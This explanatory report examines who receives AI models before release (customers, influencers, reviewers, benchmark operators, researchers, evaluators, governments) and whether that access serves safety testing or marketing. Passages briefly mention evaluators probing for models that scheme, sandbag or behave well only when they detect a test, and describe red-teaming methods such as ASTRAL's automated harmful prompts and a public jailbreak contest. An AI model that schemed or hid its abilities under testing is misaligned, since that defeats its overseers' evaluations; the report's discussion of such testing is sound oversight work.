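# Who gets AI models before release, and whether that access serves safety or marketing

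## What is pre-release access, and who gets it?

Pre-release access is the use of an AI model, finished or unfinished, before the public can use it. Companies that build large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, give this access to outsiders with different aims. Software firms want to know whether the model will work in their products, and reviewers want something to publish on launch day. Biosecurity specialists want to find out whether the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, and governments may want the same answer sooner. All of them can accurately be called early testers, so it is hard to tell from a launch announcement how much of the testing was a search for faults and how much was publicity.

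### The weeks before a launch

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). The checkpoint that an outsider tests may differ from the version released to the public. Developers also make variants for particular purposes. A very important one for testers is the helpful-only model, which the developer trains to answer every request, including harmful ones. Testers learn little from a refusal about whether the model knew the answer. With a helpful-only model, they can measure what the model can do without safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from giving harmful help.

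OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, splits a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model, sometimes weeks before anyone outside the company can.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful example because the company gave dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong abilities. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. Anthropic then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Outside groups, including government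 organisations, tested it for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic used their results in its risk assessment. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to a small set of partners for cyber defence, under the name Project Glasswing. This limited launch came six weeks after staff first got access.

Other launches have much the same parts, though these overlap and their order varies. The developer's own tests can change what a launch requires. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk policy, which requires stronger safeguards. Outside evaluators, organisations other than the developer that test a model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards, usually do a smaller share of the work. The *System Card* (2026)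 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Anthropic gave outside evaluators a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both, and their findings contributed to the launch decision.

Customers also try the model on their own work before release. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 included a section of "early feedback" from customers who had run their own tests. The developer weighs whatever evidence it has and decides whether to release the model, hold it back, add safeguards or restrict who may use it. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks.

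An outside evaluator's testing window, the time between its first access and the deadline for its findings, has to fit between a checkpoint worth testing and a launch date that the developer sets. Writing up the findings can also run close to the deadline. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, a group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

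### Five groups of recipients

Commercial partners are large customers and companies that build products on the model. Some are also trusted partners, organisations that the developer, the US government or both chose for access to a restricted model before general release. Promoters are reviewers, influencers and prominent users whose audiences the developer wants to reach.

Most academic and independent researchers, who work at universities, at non-profits or on their own, do their main work on a model after its release. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) studied six developers and found that some brought in outside researchers before release, mostly where the research matched the company's own list of risks. It describes developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that is less of a commercial threat.

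Outside evaluators specialise in different kinds of test. METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their developers or users, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three jobs for outside evaluators: running their own evaluations, reviewing the company's methods, and trying realistic tasks from their own field to judge how much the model would help. OpenAI separates the last job from red teaming, in which testers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm.

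The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but government testers are not guaranteed access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic let UK AISI test Mythos 5 but did not let it test the model's successor before release.

What these groups get differs in three ways: how early it comes, how far the developer subsidises it, and how deep it goes.

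Early access is better for fixing problems, because the developer can still retrain the model. But an early checkpoint is a poorer guide to the final product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the AI developers' industry body, recommends open-ended outside testing on models that are about to launch or have already launched, so that the findings reflect real abilities rather than artifacts of development. No single date suits both purposes, which is a reason to test more than once.

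Subsidy matters because serious testing uses a lot of computing. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the expense kept some researchers out, and that some developers reduced it with API credits, which give free or discounted use of a model through the developer's programming interface. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, subsidised use of the model, or both, though some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result.

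Access varies most in depth. Testers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. Deeper access means anything beyond that, such as reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before its answer), helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, the model's weights or internal documents. Before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI let cybersecurity and biology testers try versions with and without safeguards. It showed several other organisations the reasoning traces, which may help testers detect a model that is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that goes further, in which people from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and talk to its employees.

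*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access.

| Group | How early | How subsidised | How deep | What it is there to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial partners | Before launch, in partner trials | Varies by private agreement | The product, sometimes with looser safeguards | Results on their own work; quotable feedback |
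| Promoters | Shortly before launch | Usually free use | The product as buyers will see it | Reviews, videos, posts |
| Academic and independent researchers | Mostly after release | API credits from some developers | Mostly black-box, some fine-tuning | Papers, reports of flaws |
| Outside evaluators | From early checkpoints, for a few | Payment or API credits, which some decline | Black-box for most; reasoning traces and helpful-only versions for some | Risk findings for the developer and the system card |
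| Government testers | Before release, if the developer agrees | Public budgets pay the staff | Black-box, with reasoning traces or internal documents in some cases | Findings for the developer and for their own government |

### GPT-4 and the promises of 2023

With GPT-4, outside testing for dangers became a visible part of a major launch. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, about seven months before the public launch in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that more than 50 experts took part, from fields including disinformation, chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. They tested early versions with few safeguards, then versions with safeguards still in development, over several rounds so that later rounds could check the fixes from earlier ones. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit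 whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

OpenAI said it chose testers for their earlier research or experience, which favoured people with a higher education or an industry career. The testers also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought this selection had probably affected how they understood particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding people favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already worry about. Its next big exercise, for GPT-4o in 2024, was broader. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

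In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. Most already did some red teaming internally, but this was the first time all seven had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. In the full text, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red teaming, "drawing on independent domain experts", for major public releases, and reports on the safety evaluations they had done. But the promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it didn't cover a model that only caught up with a rival's.

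The text also set no minimum length or depth of testing and no rule for choosing the experts. The Associated Press reported that day, in a story PBS ran as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the pledges gave no detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Read literally, the text allowed a company to comply by inviting a few friendly specialists to test for a few days.

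Three years later, the main American instrument was still a pledge. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

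### Telling useful access from publicity

These programmes are hard to sort into safety testing and marketing because the motives have been mixed from the start. The 2023 commitments list successful products, public confidence and national security together as reasons for red teaming. OpenAI wants outside assessors to catch its blind spots and also to build trust in its evaluations. Brundage and colleagues, who want far tougher scrutiny than now exists, hope that passing an audit will help a company win customers, since that would give its rivals a reason to be audited too.

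One programme can therefore do both jobs. A customer's trial may turn up a serious fault, and a respected evaluator's name in a system card may reassure buyers. A developer with the best intentions can still hand over a model too late for anyone to learn much from it. Outsiders can rarely check a company's motives anyway. They have a better chance of checking the arrangements, and five conditions matter most:

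- The developer chooses testers for their ability to find faults. Expertise is part of this, and so is a willingness to look where the company would prefer they didn't. A large audience or a large contract is no substitute for either.
- Testers have enough time and depth for the question. An afternoon of black-box access might expose a weak filter. It won't settle whether a model hides its abilities when it suspects a test.
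- Testers may report what they find. Many work under publication review, a developer's contractual right to read, and sometimes approve, what an evaluator publishes. Whether that right covers only trade secrets or also unwelcome conclusions makes a large difference.
- A finding can still change the release. This depends on the calendar, and on whether anyone with the power to delay a launch or add a safeguard reads the result before deciding.
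- The public can learn of it. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and leave out their names, so that nobody can follow up with them.

The condition about the public differs in kind from the rest, because testing can make users safer without it. A tester can find a flaw and the developer can fix it without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum seems to have this private benefit in mind, since its principles for effective assessments cover rigour, expertise, access and security, but not publication. But if nothing is published, people outside the company can't tell whether it fixed a flaw, ignored one, or relied on a test that was never likely to find one.

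## What do customers, reviewers and influencers get, and what do labs get back?

Commercial partners and promoters get early access mostly in exchange for things a developer can use at launch, such as bug reports, quotations, videos and benchmark scores. The terms differ considerably between software firms, bloggers and leaderboard operators, and so does how much readers can learn from what each publishes.

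### Customers

A software company that builds on a model can use early access to rewrite its prompts, find out what breaks, and have the new model in its product on launch day, when competitors without access are only beginning. Partners in restricted cybersecurity releases get a model that the public can't get at all. In return, the lab gets bug reports from real work and quotations for its announcement, like the "early feedback" that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.

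Kilo Code, a coding platform, sells AI labs testing and publicity as one package. It offers beta testing by its users, with "detailed insights on model performance, capabilities, and edge cases". It also offers free introductory access for those users, promotion on its own channels and "authentic developer testimonials from real usage". It advertises that more than 1,500 developers registered for its live event on Google's Gemini 3, and that more than 1,000 attended a webinar it held with Anthropic after testing Claude Opus 4.5. This sales pitch is weak evidence that the service works, but it suggests that labs will buy testing and publicity from the same supplier.

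Customer testimonials are heavily filtered. The developer picks which quotations to print, and the customer has little reason to supply a bad one, since it is about to sell a product that runs on the model and wants early access to the next one. Complaints go to the developer in private, where they may well be useful. Readers of the announcement can't tell how many customers tried the new model and preferred the old one.

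### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put a working connection to it on a public website so that anyone could try it. OpenAI shut down access for all the artists about three hours later.

Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote in *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS* that OpenAI had invited about 300 artists to work with Sora as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". The signatories had come to believe that their real job was "art washing", or telling the world that Sora was useful to artists. They objected to unpaid bug testing for a company worth $150 billion, and to a competition in which OpenAI would screen the films of a chosen few. They also wrote that OpenAI's staff had to approve every output before an artist could share it. They said they were not against AI tools in art, and that they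 probably wouldn't have been invited if they had been.

An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the charge in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), saying that taking part was voluntary, with "no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". The spokesperson said hundreds of artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to put first, and that it would keep supporting artists with free access, grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that artists only had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private.

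The two accounts are mostly compatible, and the programme they describe doesn't look much like testing. A tester with no duty to report faults may not report any. OpenAI's reply, as Goldman reported it, did not address the letter's most serious complaint, the approval rule. If a company can veto each video, the public will see the good ones, whatever the artists think of the tool. OpenAI may still have learned a lot from the artists in private, but it gave no example of a safeguard they had changed.

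### Reviewers and the GPT-5 preview

A reviewer with early access can publish on release day, when interest in the model is highest. The developer gets attention and usually controls the timing through an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set hour.

One reviewer, Simon Willison (2025), wrote down the terms of his early access to GPT-5, which launched on 7 August 2025. A couple of weeks before the launch, OpenAI invited him and four other developers, Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, to its headquarters. Willison had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a video release, and could only guess which model the event was about. OpenAI paid the five for a couple of hours of their time, and a professional film crew recorded them trying GPT-5. The video was on YouTube by launch day.

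These reviewers therefore also appeared in OpenAI's marketing, though that doesn't make their opinions false. Willison disclosed the payment, so readers could at least take it into account, and mentioned no restriction on criticism. In a launch-day review, after about two weeks with GPT-5, Willison called it "my new favorite model" but also "not a dramatic departure" from earlier ones. In September 2025 Willison made a similar disclosure about a Microsoft preview, for which the company covered a flight, a hotel and some dinners but paid no fee.

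According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the following week, Browne loved GPT-5, but many other people hated it, and some called Browne a shill. Browne then made a second video explaining that the released GPT-5 was different from the one in the early tests. The blogger suspected that taking part in the launch had also amplified Browne's enthusiasm, though Browne denied that it had any influence. The blogger admitted to having been similarly affected when recording a podcast at a conference.

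Wang gave a third explanation in Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, arguing that early testers had already been through a period of adjustment that everyone else was only starting, so a swing in public opinion was predictable. Wang had also tried the model on a real codebase where dozens of hours of work with a competing tool had failed, and was impressed.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these explanations is right. A reviewer may have used a different checkpoint, been influenced by other people's reactions, or learned how to use the model. Only the developer could settle whether the checkpoint was different, by publishing which one the reviewers had.

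A developer can also get a fair idea of what a reviewer will write from their past praise. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had early access to GPT-5, published what he called "a short and enthusiastic review". In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of reactions to the launch, Zvi pointed out that Cowen had also been a big booster of OpenAI's o1 and o3. OpenAI may not have chosen Cowen for that reason, but it could have reasonably expected a favorable review.

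### Influencers and the summer camp

Some promoters get much more than a few paid hours. Aftermath, drawing on CNBC reporting from early 2026, described Megan Lieu, a business influencer whose biggest sponsorship to date was with Anthropic. She did not say what Anthropic paid, but her largest contracts with any client are normally around $30,000. An agency founder told CNBC that many AI companies have so much money that "they don't care to negotiate". By September 2026, OpenAI was increasing its use of influencers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*.

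The best-known case was a retreat over the first weekend of August 2026, when OpenAI took a group of creators to Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley where a room can cost more than $2,000 a night. The Week's *OpenAI's summer camp for influencers backfires* (2026) lists lessons on OpenAI's latest tools, a session with a beekeeper, and gifts of branded canvas bags and honey. The lessons were about ChatGPT Work, which had just launched, so this was not pre-release access, but it was the same exchange of access for attention, without any testing.

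Commenters criticised the creators as soon as the videos appeared, citing the energy and water that data centres use, the threat to jobs, and OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Meredith Lynch, a creator who covers politics and pop culture, said the retreat felt like a "propaganda trip". *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a 'comms disaster' instead* (Sataua, 2026) quoted the commentator Andrew Yeung, who guessed that the retreat cost $10,000 a head and thought OpenAI should have spent the money teaching the general public about AI.

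OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the event was educational and would give creators direct experience of the tools, which they could then demonstrate to their audiences. In the fuller statement that Quartz (2026) printed, Pusateri called creators "an important part of our community" and said the company valued those who "ask tough questions". OpenAI also described such events as standard practice in the industry, with some justification, since Anthropic had held a dinner for creators and Microsoft had hosted influencers at the Super Bowl. Grace McCarrick, one of the guests, hadn't expected any controversy and called the critics hypocrites for using smartphones and social media. The reaction may have been milder than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI's influencer trip turns creator access into a trust test*, a post on the marketing trade blog ContentGrip, cites an analysis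 by the media-monitoring firm CARMA in which favourable talk outweighed negative.

Most of this argument was about whether anyone should promote an AI company at all. To decide how far to trust the posts, readers need to know whether OpenAI paid the guests, covered their travel and rooms, or required them to post. Business Insider asked OpenAI these questions, but OpenAI did not answer, according to a Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026).

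### FrontierMath and its silent sponsor

Benchmark operators, who run the standard tests used to compare models, also trade with developers. An operator that can test a model early has results to publish on launch day, and the developer gets a score or ranking from someone else. With FrontierMath, the developer also got access to the test.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which announced it in November 2024. Existing models solved less than 2% of them. The next month OpenAI introduced its o3 model with a score of 25.2%, and The Decoder noted that the company used the result in its marketing. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

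Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that was still being prepared, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor in public. It asked before the benchmark's November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or could see them until a contractor complained publicly.

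More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark, and many of them didn't know OpenAI was involved. After the contractor's complaint, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Epoch AI also said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had failed to do so systematically.

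In Epoch AI's defence, problems of this quality are expensive, and it had approached several possible funders. It could still test any company's model on them and publish the results. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the material.

This doesn't mean that o3's score was wrong, but readers had thought that no AI company had seen the test, when one company had most of the answers and its competitors had none. Even without training on the problems, a developer with that access can gain an advantage by running each new version of a model against the test and keeping only the changes that raise the score.

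### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

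Developers can enter unreleased models in Arena under an anonymous label, which gives them an early indication of how much the public will like each version. Under an earlier set of rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, they also got up to 20% of the votes as data. Visitors get to try models that they can't find elsewhere. Arena gets customers too. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analyst's note, reports that labs on the public leaderboard also pay for private evaluations, and that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests.

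Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the leaderboard in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from the first three months of 2025 and counted each developer's anonymous entries. Meta had 27 in March, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10, and no academic lab had any. A developer could test many variants, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished.

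They then tried it themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Developers also get data from private entries, because they see the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

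Many of the researchers had a stake in the results because they worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The researchers began the study after noticing that a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclosed all this in the paper.

Arena disputed much of it. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as its systems could handle. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It argued that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between their scores was noise. It also argued that ArenaHard used an AI judge on a fixed set of 500 questions, so its results were weak evidence about human votes. Arena estimated that private testing added only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that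 this benefit fell towards zero as new votes came in.

Arena was right to object to the largest number in the paper, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants. That figure depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and it doesn't fit with the gain of about 50 points from 20 variants that the paper gives elsewhere. But the main charge, cherry-picking, holds even if the differences between scores are noise. If two identical models can come out 17 points apart by luck, a developer that is allowed to choose which score to publish will publish the higher one. Willison found Arena's first response on social media disappointing because it skipped over the cherry-picking.

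### The best of 27

Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, with true quality *μ*. Each one's score is *μ* plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. A single score is right on average. The highest of the 27 is not:

E[highest of 27 scores] ≈ *μ* + 2.0*σ*

This happens because an unusually lucky score becomes more likely as the number of variants grows. Any one score has a 2.3% chance of being two or more standard deviations too high. The chance that all 27 scores avoid this is 0.977^27, or about 54%. So there is a 46% chance that at least one variant's score is inflated by that much, and the developer publishes that one.

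In the experiment with identical copies, the margins of error were a little over 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the error in each score (*σ*) was about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high, enough to move past several models. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a smaller *σ* of about 5 points, since the best of 50 scores is about 2.25 standard deviations too high. The two sides agree that the bias is upward but disagree about its size.

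Meta's 27 variants were surely not identical, and nobody outside Meta and Arena knows their scores. When variants differ in quality, choosing the top scorer selects for some real quality as well as luck. Arena made this point, and thinks it good that its votes help developers find their best model. Arena is also right that new votes reduce the effect of luck. If a model launches with 3,000 votes from private testing and collects 3,000 more, the bias roughly halves, but only after the launch-day headlines have run.

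New votes can't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one the public gets. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was a version customised to please human voters, not the one people could download. In an April 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, Arena promised to tighten its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

It has since done so in part. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated on 30 April 2026, requires a developer that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if they differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. Scores from anonymous testing now count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. But Singh and colleagues had also asked for a published limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for a ban on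 hiding scores. The current version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has neither. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results in private.

### What praise from invited reviewers is worth

Picking reviewers can bias the result in the same way. In an invented example, a company can invite any of 100 reviewers, of whom 40 would like its new model and 60 would not. It invites ten, and eight of them write favourable reviews.

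The company invited 8 of the 40 reviewers who would like the model (20%) and 2 of the 60 who wouldn't (3.3%), so it was six times as likely to invite a favourable reviewer. A reader who sees eight good reviews out of ten might conclude that 80% of reviewers like the model, which is twice the true figure. A reader who knew about the sixfold difference could correct for it by dividing the odds of a good review, 4 to 1, by six, which gives 2 to 3, or 40%. But nobody outside the company knows it, and a reader with no idea how the company chose can't tell from the reviews whether most reviewers would like the model.

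The praise still carries a little information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good model would please 60% of all reviewers and a mediocre one 40%, and that the company favours likely fans by the same factor of six.

| One review | If the model is good | If it is mediocre | What the review suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise from a random reviewer | 60% | 40% | Good, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Praise from an invited reviewer | 90% | 80% | Good, by about 1.1 to 1 |
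| Criticism from a random reviewer | 40% | 60% | Mediocre, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Criticism from an invited reviewer | 10% | 20% | Mediocre, by 2 to 1 |

Praise from an invited reviewer should hardly change the reader's mind, because the reviewer would probably have written it whether or not the model was good. For the same reason, criticism from that reviewer deserves more weight than criticism from a stranger. This bias can arise without any deviousness by the company, which may invite people who know its tools well and therefore tend to like them. The bias matters less for claims that readers can check, such as a prompt printed with the model's answer, although a reviewer can still choose which prompts to print.

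### Why ordinary use still finds faults

There is still a good case for giving unreleased models to people who are not safety specialists. Specialist evaluators look for dangers that someone has already thought of, while customers use the model for whatever they happen to be working on, and there are many more of them. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a thousand. If a team runs 300 conversations, there is a 26% chance that the fault appears at least once. If early users run 3,000 between them, the chance rises to 95%, though someone still has to notice and report it.

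GPT-5 had faults of this everyday kind. OpenAI made it the only option in ChatGPT without warning, and the router, which decides which version of the model answers a question, failed immediately. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts how the company had to give paying users their older models back. If a few thousand ordinary users had tried the finished app a week earlier, they might have caught the broken router. They might also have warned OpenAI how attached people were to GPT-4o, whose removal set off what Platformer described as a major user backlash. Tests of the model's knowledge of virology or of whether it schemes would not have caught the router fault, and five developers in front of a film crew were not well placed to catch it either.

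Early users can only help if the company acts on their reports. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some early testers had felt that something was off. Ordinary users will also miss many problems, since few could recognise dangerous advice about viruses or a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test.

Early users find more faults when they are numerous, varied and free to complain, whether or not they have an audience. A developer that wanted only bug reports could get them from little-known customers and leave the quotations out of its announcement. Arena's anonymous tests come fairly close to this, because the voters don't know whose model they are judging and have nothing to gain by praising it. The developer introduces bias afterwards, when it chooses which score to publish.

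## How are academic and independent researchers chosen, and how long does it take?

Most academic and independent researchers have to apply for access because they rarely have a large contract or audience to offer a developer. Developers run several programmes for them, but nearly all provide free or cheap use of models that are already public. OpenAI invited outsiders to apply to test unreleased models in two calls, one in 2023 and one in December 2024, and both have closed.

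### Two open calls for unreleased models

OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023 as a standing pool of experts, so it wouldn't have to recruit a new group before every big launch. OpenAI (2023) wanted people with expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted a mix of backgrounds, countries and languages, which GPT-4's testers had lacked. Applicants didn't need technical skills or experience with AI.

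OpenAI decides which members work on each project, pays them for their time and requires a non-disclosure agreement. A member might contribute as little as five hours a year, and some projects involve models that are already public, so members don't necessarily see new models early. Harrington and Vermeulen noted that members occasionally got deeper access, including to base models, which lack some of the safety training, but could find no public information about who had got in. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI said it might reopen them, but its announcement still listed them as closed in June 2026.

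On 20 December 2024, during a series of daily announcements called "12 Days of OpenAI", OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its models. The main announcement that day was a set of early test results for o3. Researchers had until 10 January to apply. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI asked for new evaluations and for controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. It said the programme would not replace its formal safety testing. The version of the announcement online since applications closed gives no selection criteria or decision date.

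OpenAI's short *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed researchers to use the model only for safety research and barred them from sharing their access or training other models on its answers. OpenAI could read their prompts to enforce this, and could withdraw access without notice. Like the Sora artists, the researchers had no duty to report anything. These terms gave OpenAI no right to review publications, although its general business terms also applied.

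### Nine days with o3-mini

*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of one team that OpenAI accepted. Researchers at two Spanish universities, Mondragon and Seville, tested an early version of the model with their own tool, ASTRAL. The tool uses one language model to write harmful requests, sends them to the model under test, and uses another language model to judge the answers.

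ASTRAL spreads its requests evenly across 420 combinations of 14 categories of harm, 6 writing styles and 5 persuasion techniques. The team already had 3,780 prompts from November 2024, nine for each combination. In January 2025 it generated 15 more for each, drawing on current news, and ran all 10,080 between 21 and 29 January.

ASTRAL's judge marked 151 answers as unsafe or uncertain. The researchers read those and confirmed 87 as unsafe. They didn't check the answers the judge marked safe, so they would have missed any unsafe ones among them.

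o3-mini gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the 5,589 prompts that got through OpenAI's filter. The filter rejected another 4,491 with a "policy violation" error, apparently before they reached the model. With those included, the rate was 0.9%. The researchers couldn't switch the filter off and didn't know whether the public version would have it. They advised OpenAI to run the rejected prompts again if it wouldn't.

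The filter also makes it harder to compare o3-mini with older models. On the first 3,780 prompts, the researchers confirmed 32 unsafe answers from o3-mini, while ASTRAL had earlier found 215 from GPT-4o. But the filter blocked more than half of these prompts for o3-mini, and GPT-4o had no such filter. With deeper access, the team could have tested the model and the filter separately.

Some of the 87 answers are also debatable. Politics and controversial topics made up 33 of the 87, and many of those 33 answered prompts about President Trump's pardons for the January 6 rioters. The researchers acknowledged that culture affected their judgment. In one case, o3-mini argued for civilian gun ownership, which is a more ordinary opinion in some countries than in Spain.

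OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, only two days after the tests ended. That might be enough time to adjust a filter, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) described two other exercises under external red teaming. In one, testers compared anonymous answers from o3-mini and two earlier models. In the other, the company Gray Swan hosted a public contest to get past the model's safeguards. Contestants could attack a near-final checkpoint from 4 January, six days before the deadline for researchers to apply for early access.

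OpenAI got some good publicity as well as the bug reports. The Spanish team concluded that o3-mini was highly safe. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team judged it much safer than its Chinese competitor, which gave unsafe answers to almost 12% of 1,260 harmful prompts. In both studies, OpenAI's filter stopped many of the prompts. Both papers disclose this, so readers can take it into account.

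### Credits for released models

In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen compared what six developers offered researchers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. They read the companies' policies and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April, and updated the comparison in August. They also built on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had published that March.

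OpenAI took four to six weeks to process an application for API credits. Anthropic reviewed applications on the first Monday of each month and gave $1,000 in credits for safety and alignment research. Its grantees could not fine-tune the models and still had to follow the usage policy. Cohere offered grants to researchers who planned to publish in peer-reviewed venues, but did not say how long decisions took. Google and Midjourney had no such programme, and Midjourney banned automated prompting, which ruled out most large-scale tests.

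Applicants sent developers a research plan and a profile, but could see little of how the developers chose among them. OpenAI didn't reply to applicants it turned down. Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped, and found that developers put few resources into selection, which contributed to backlogs.

Developers also donated to the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which the US National Science Foundation gives US-based researchers computing power and access to models. OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for work on safety, evaluations and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud computing credits, along with access to models such as GPT-4. Anthropic gave credits to ten researchers for projects on climate change and excluded research on its own model, Claude. A donor could therefore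 prevent researchers from using its donation to study its own model, even where a public body chose the recipients.

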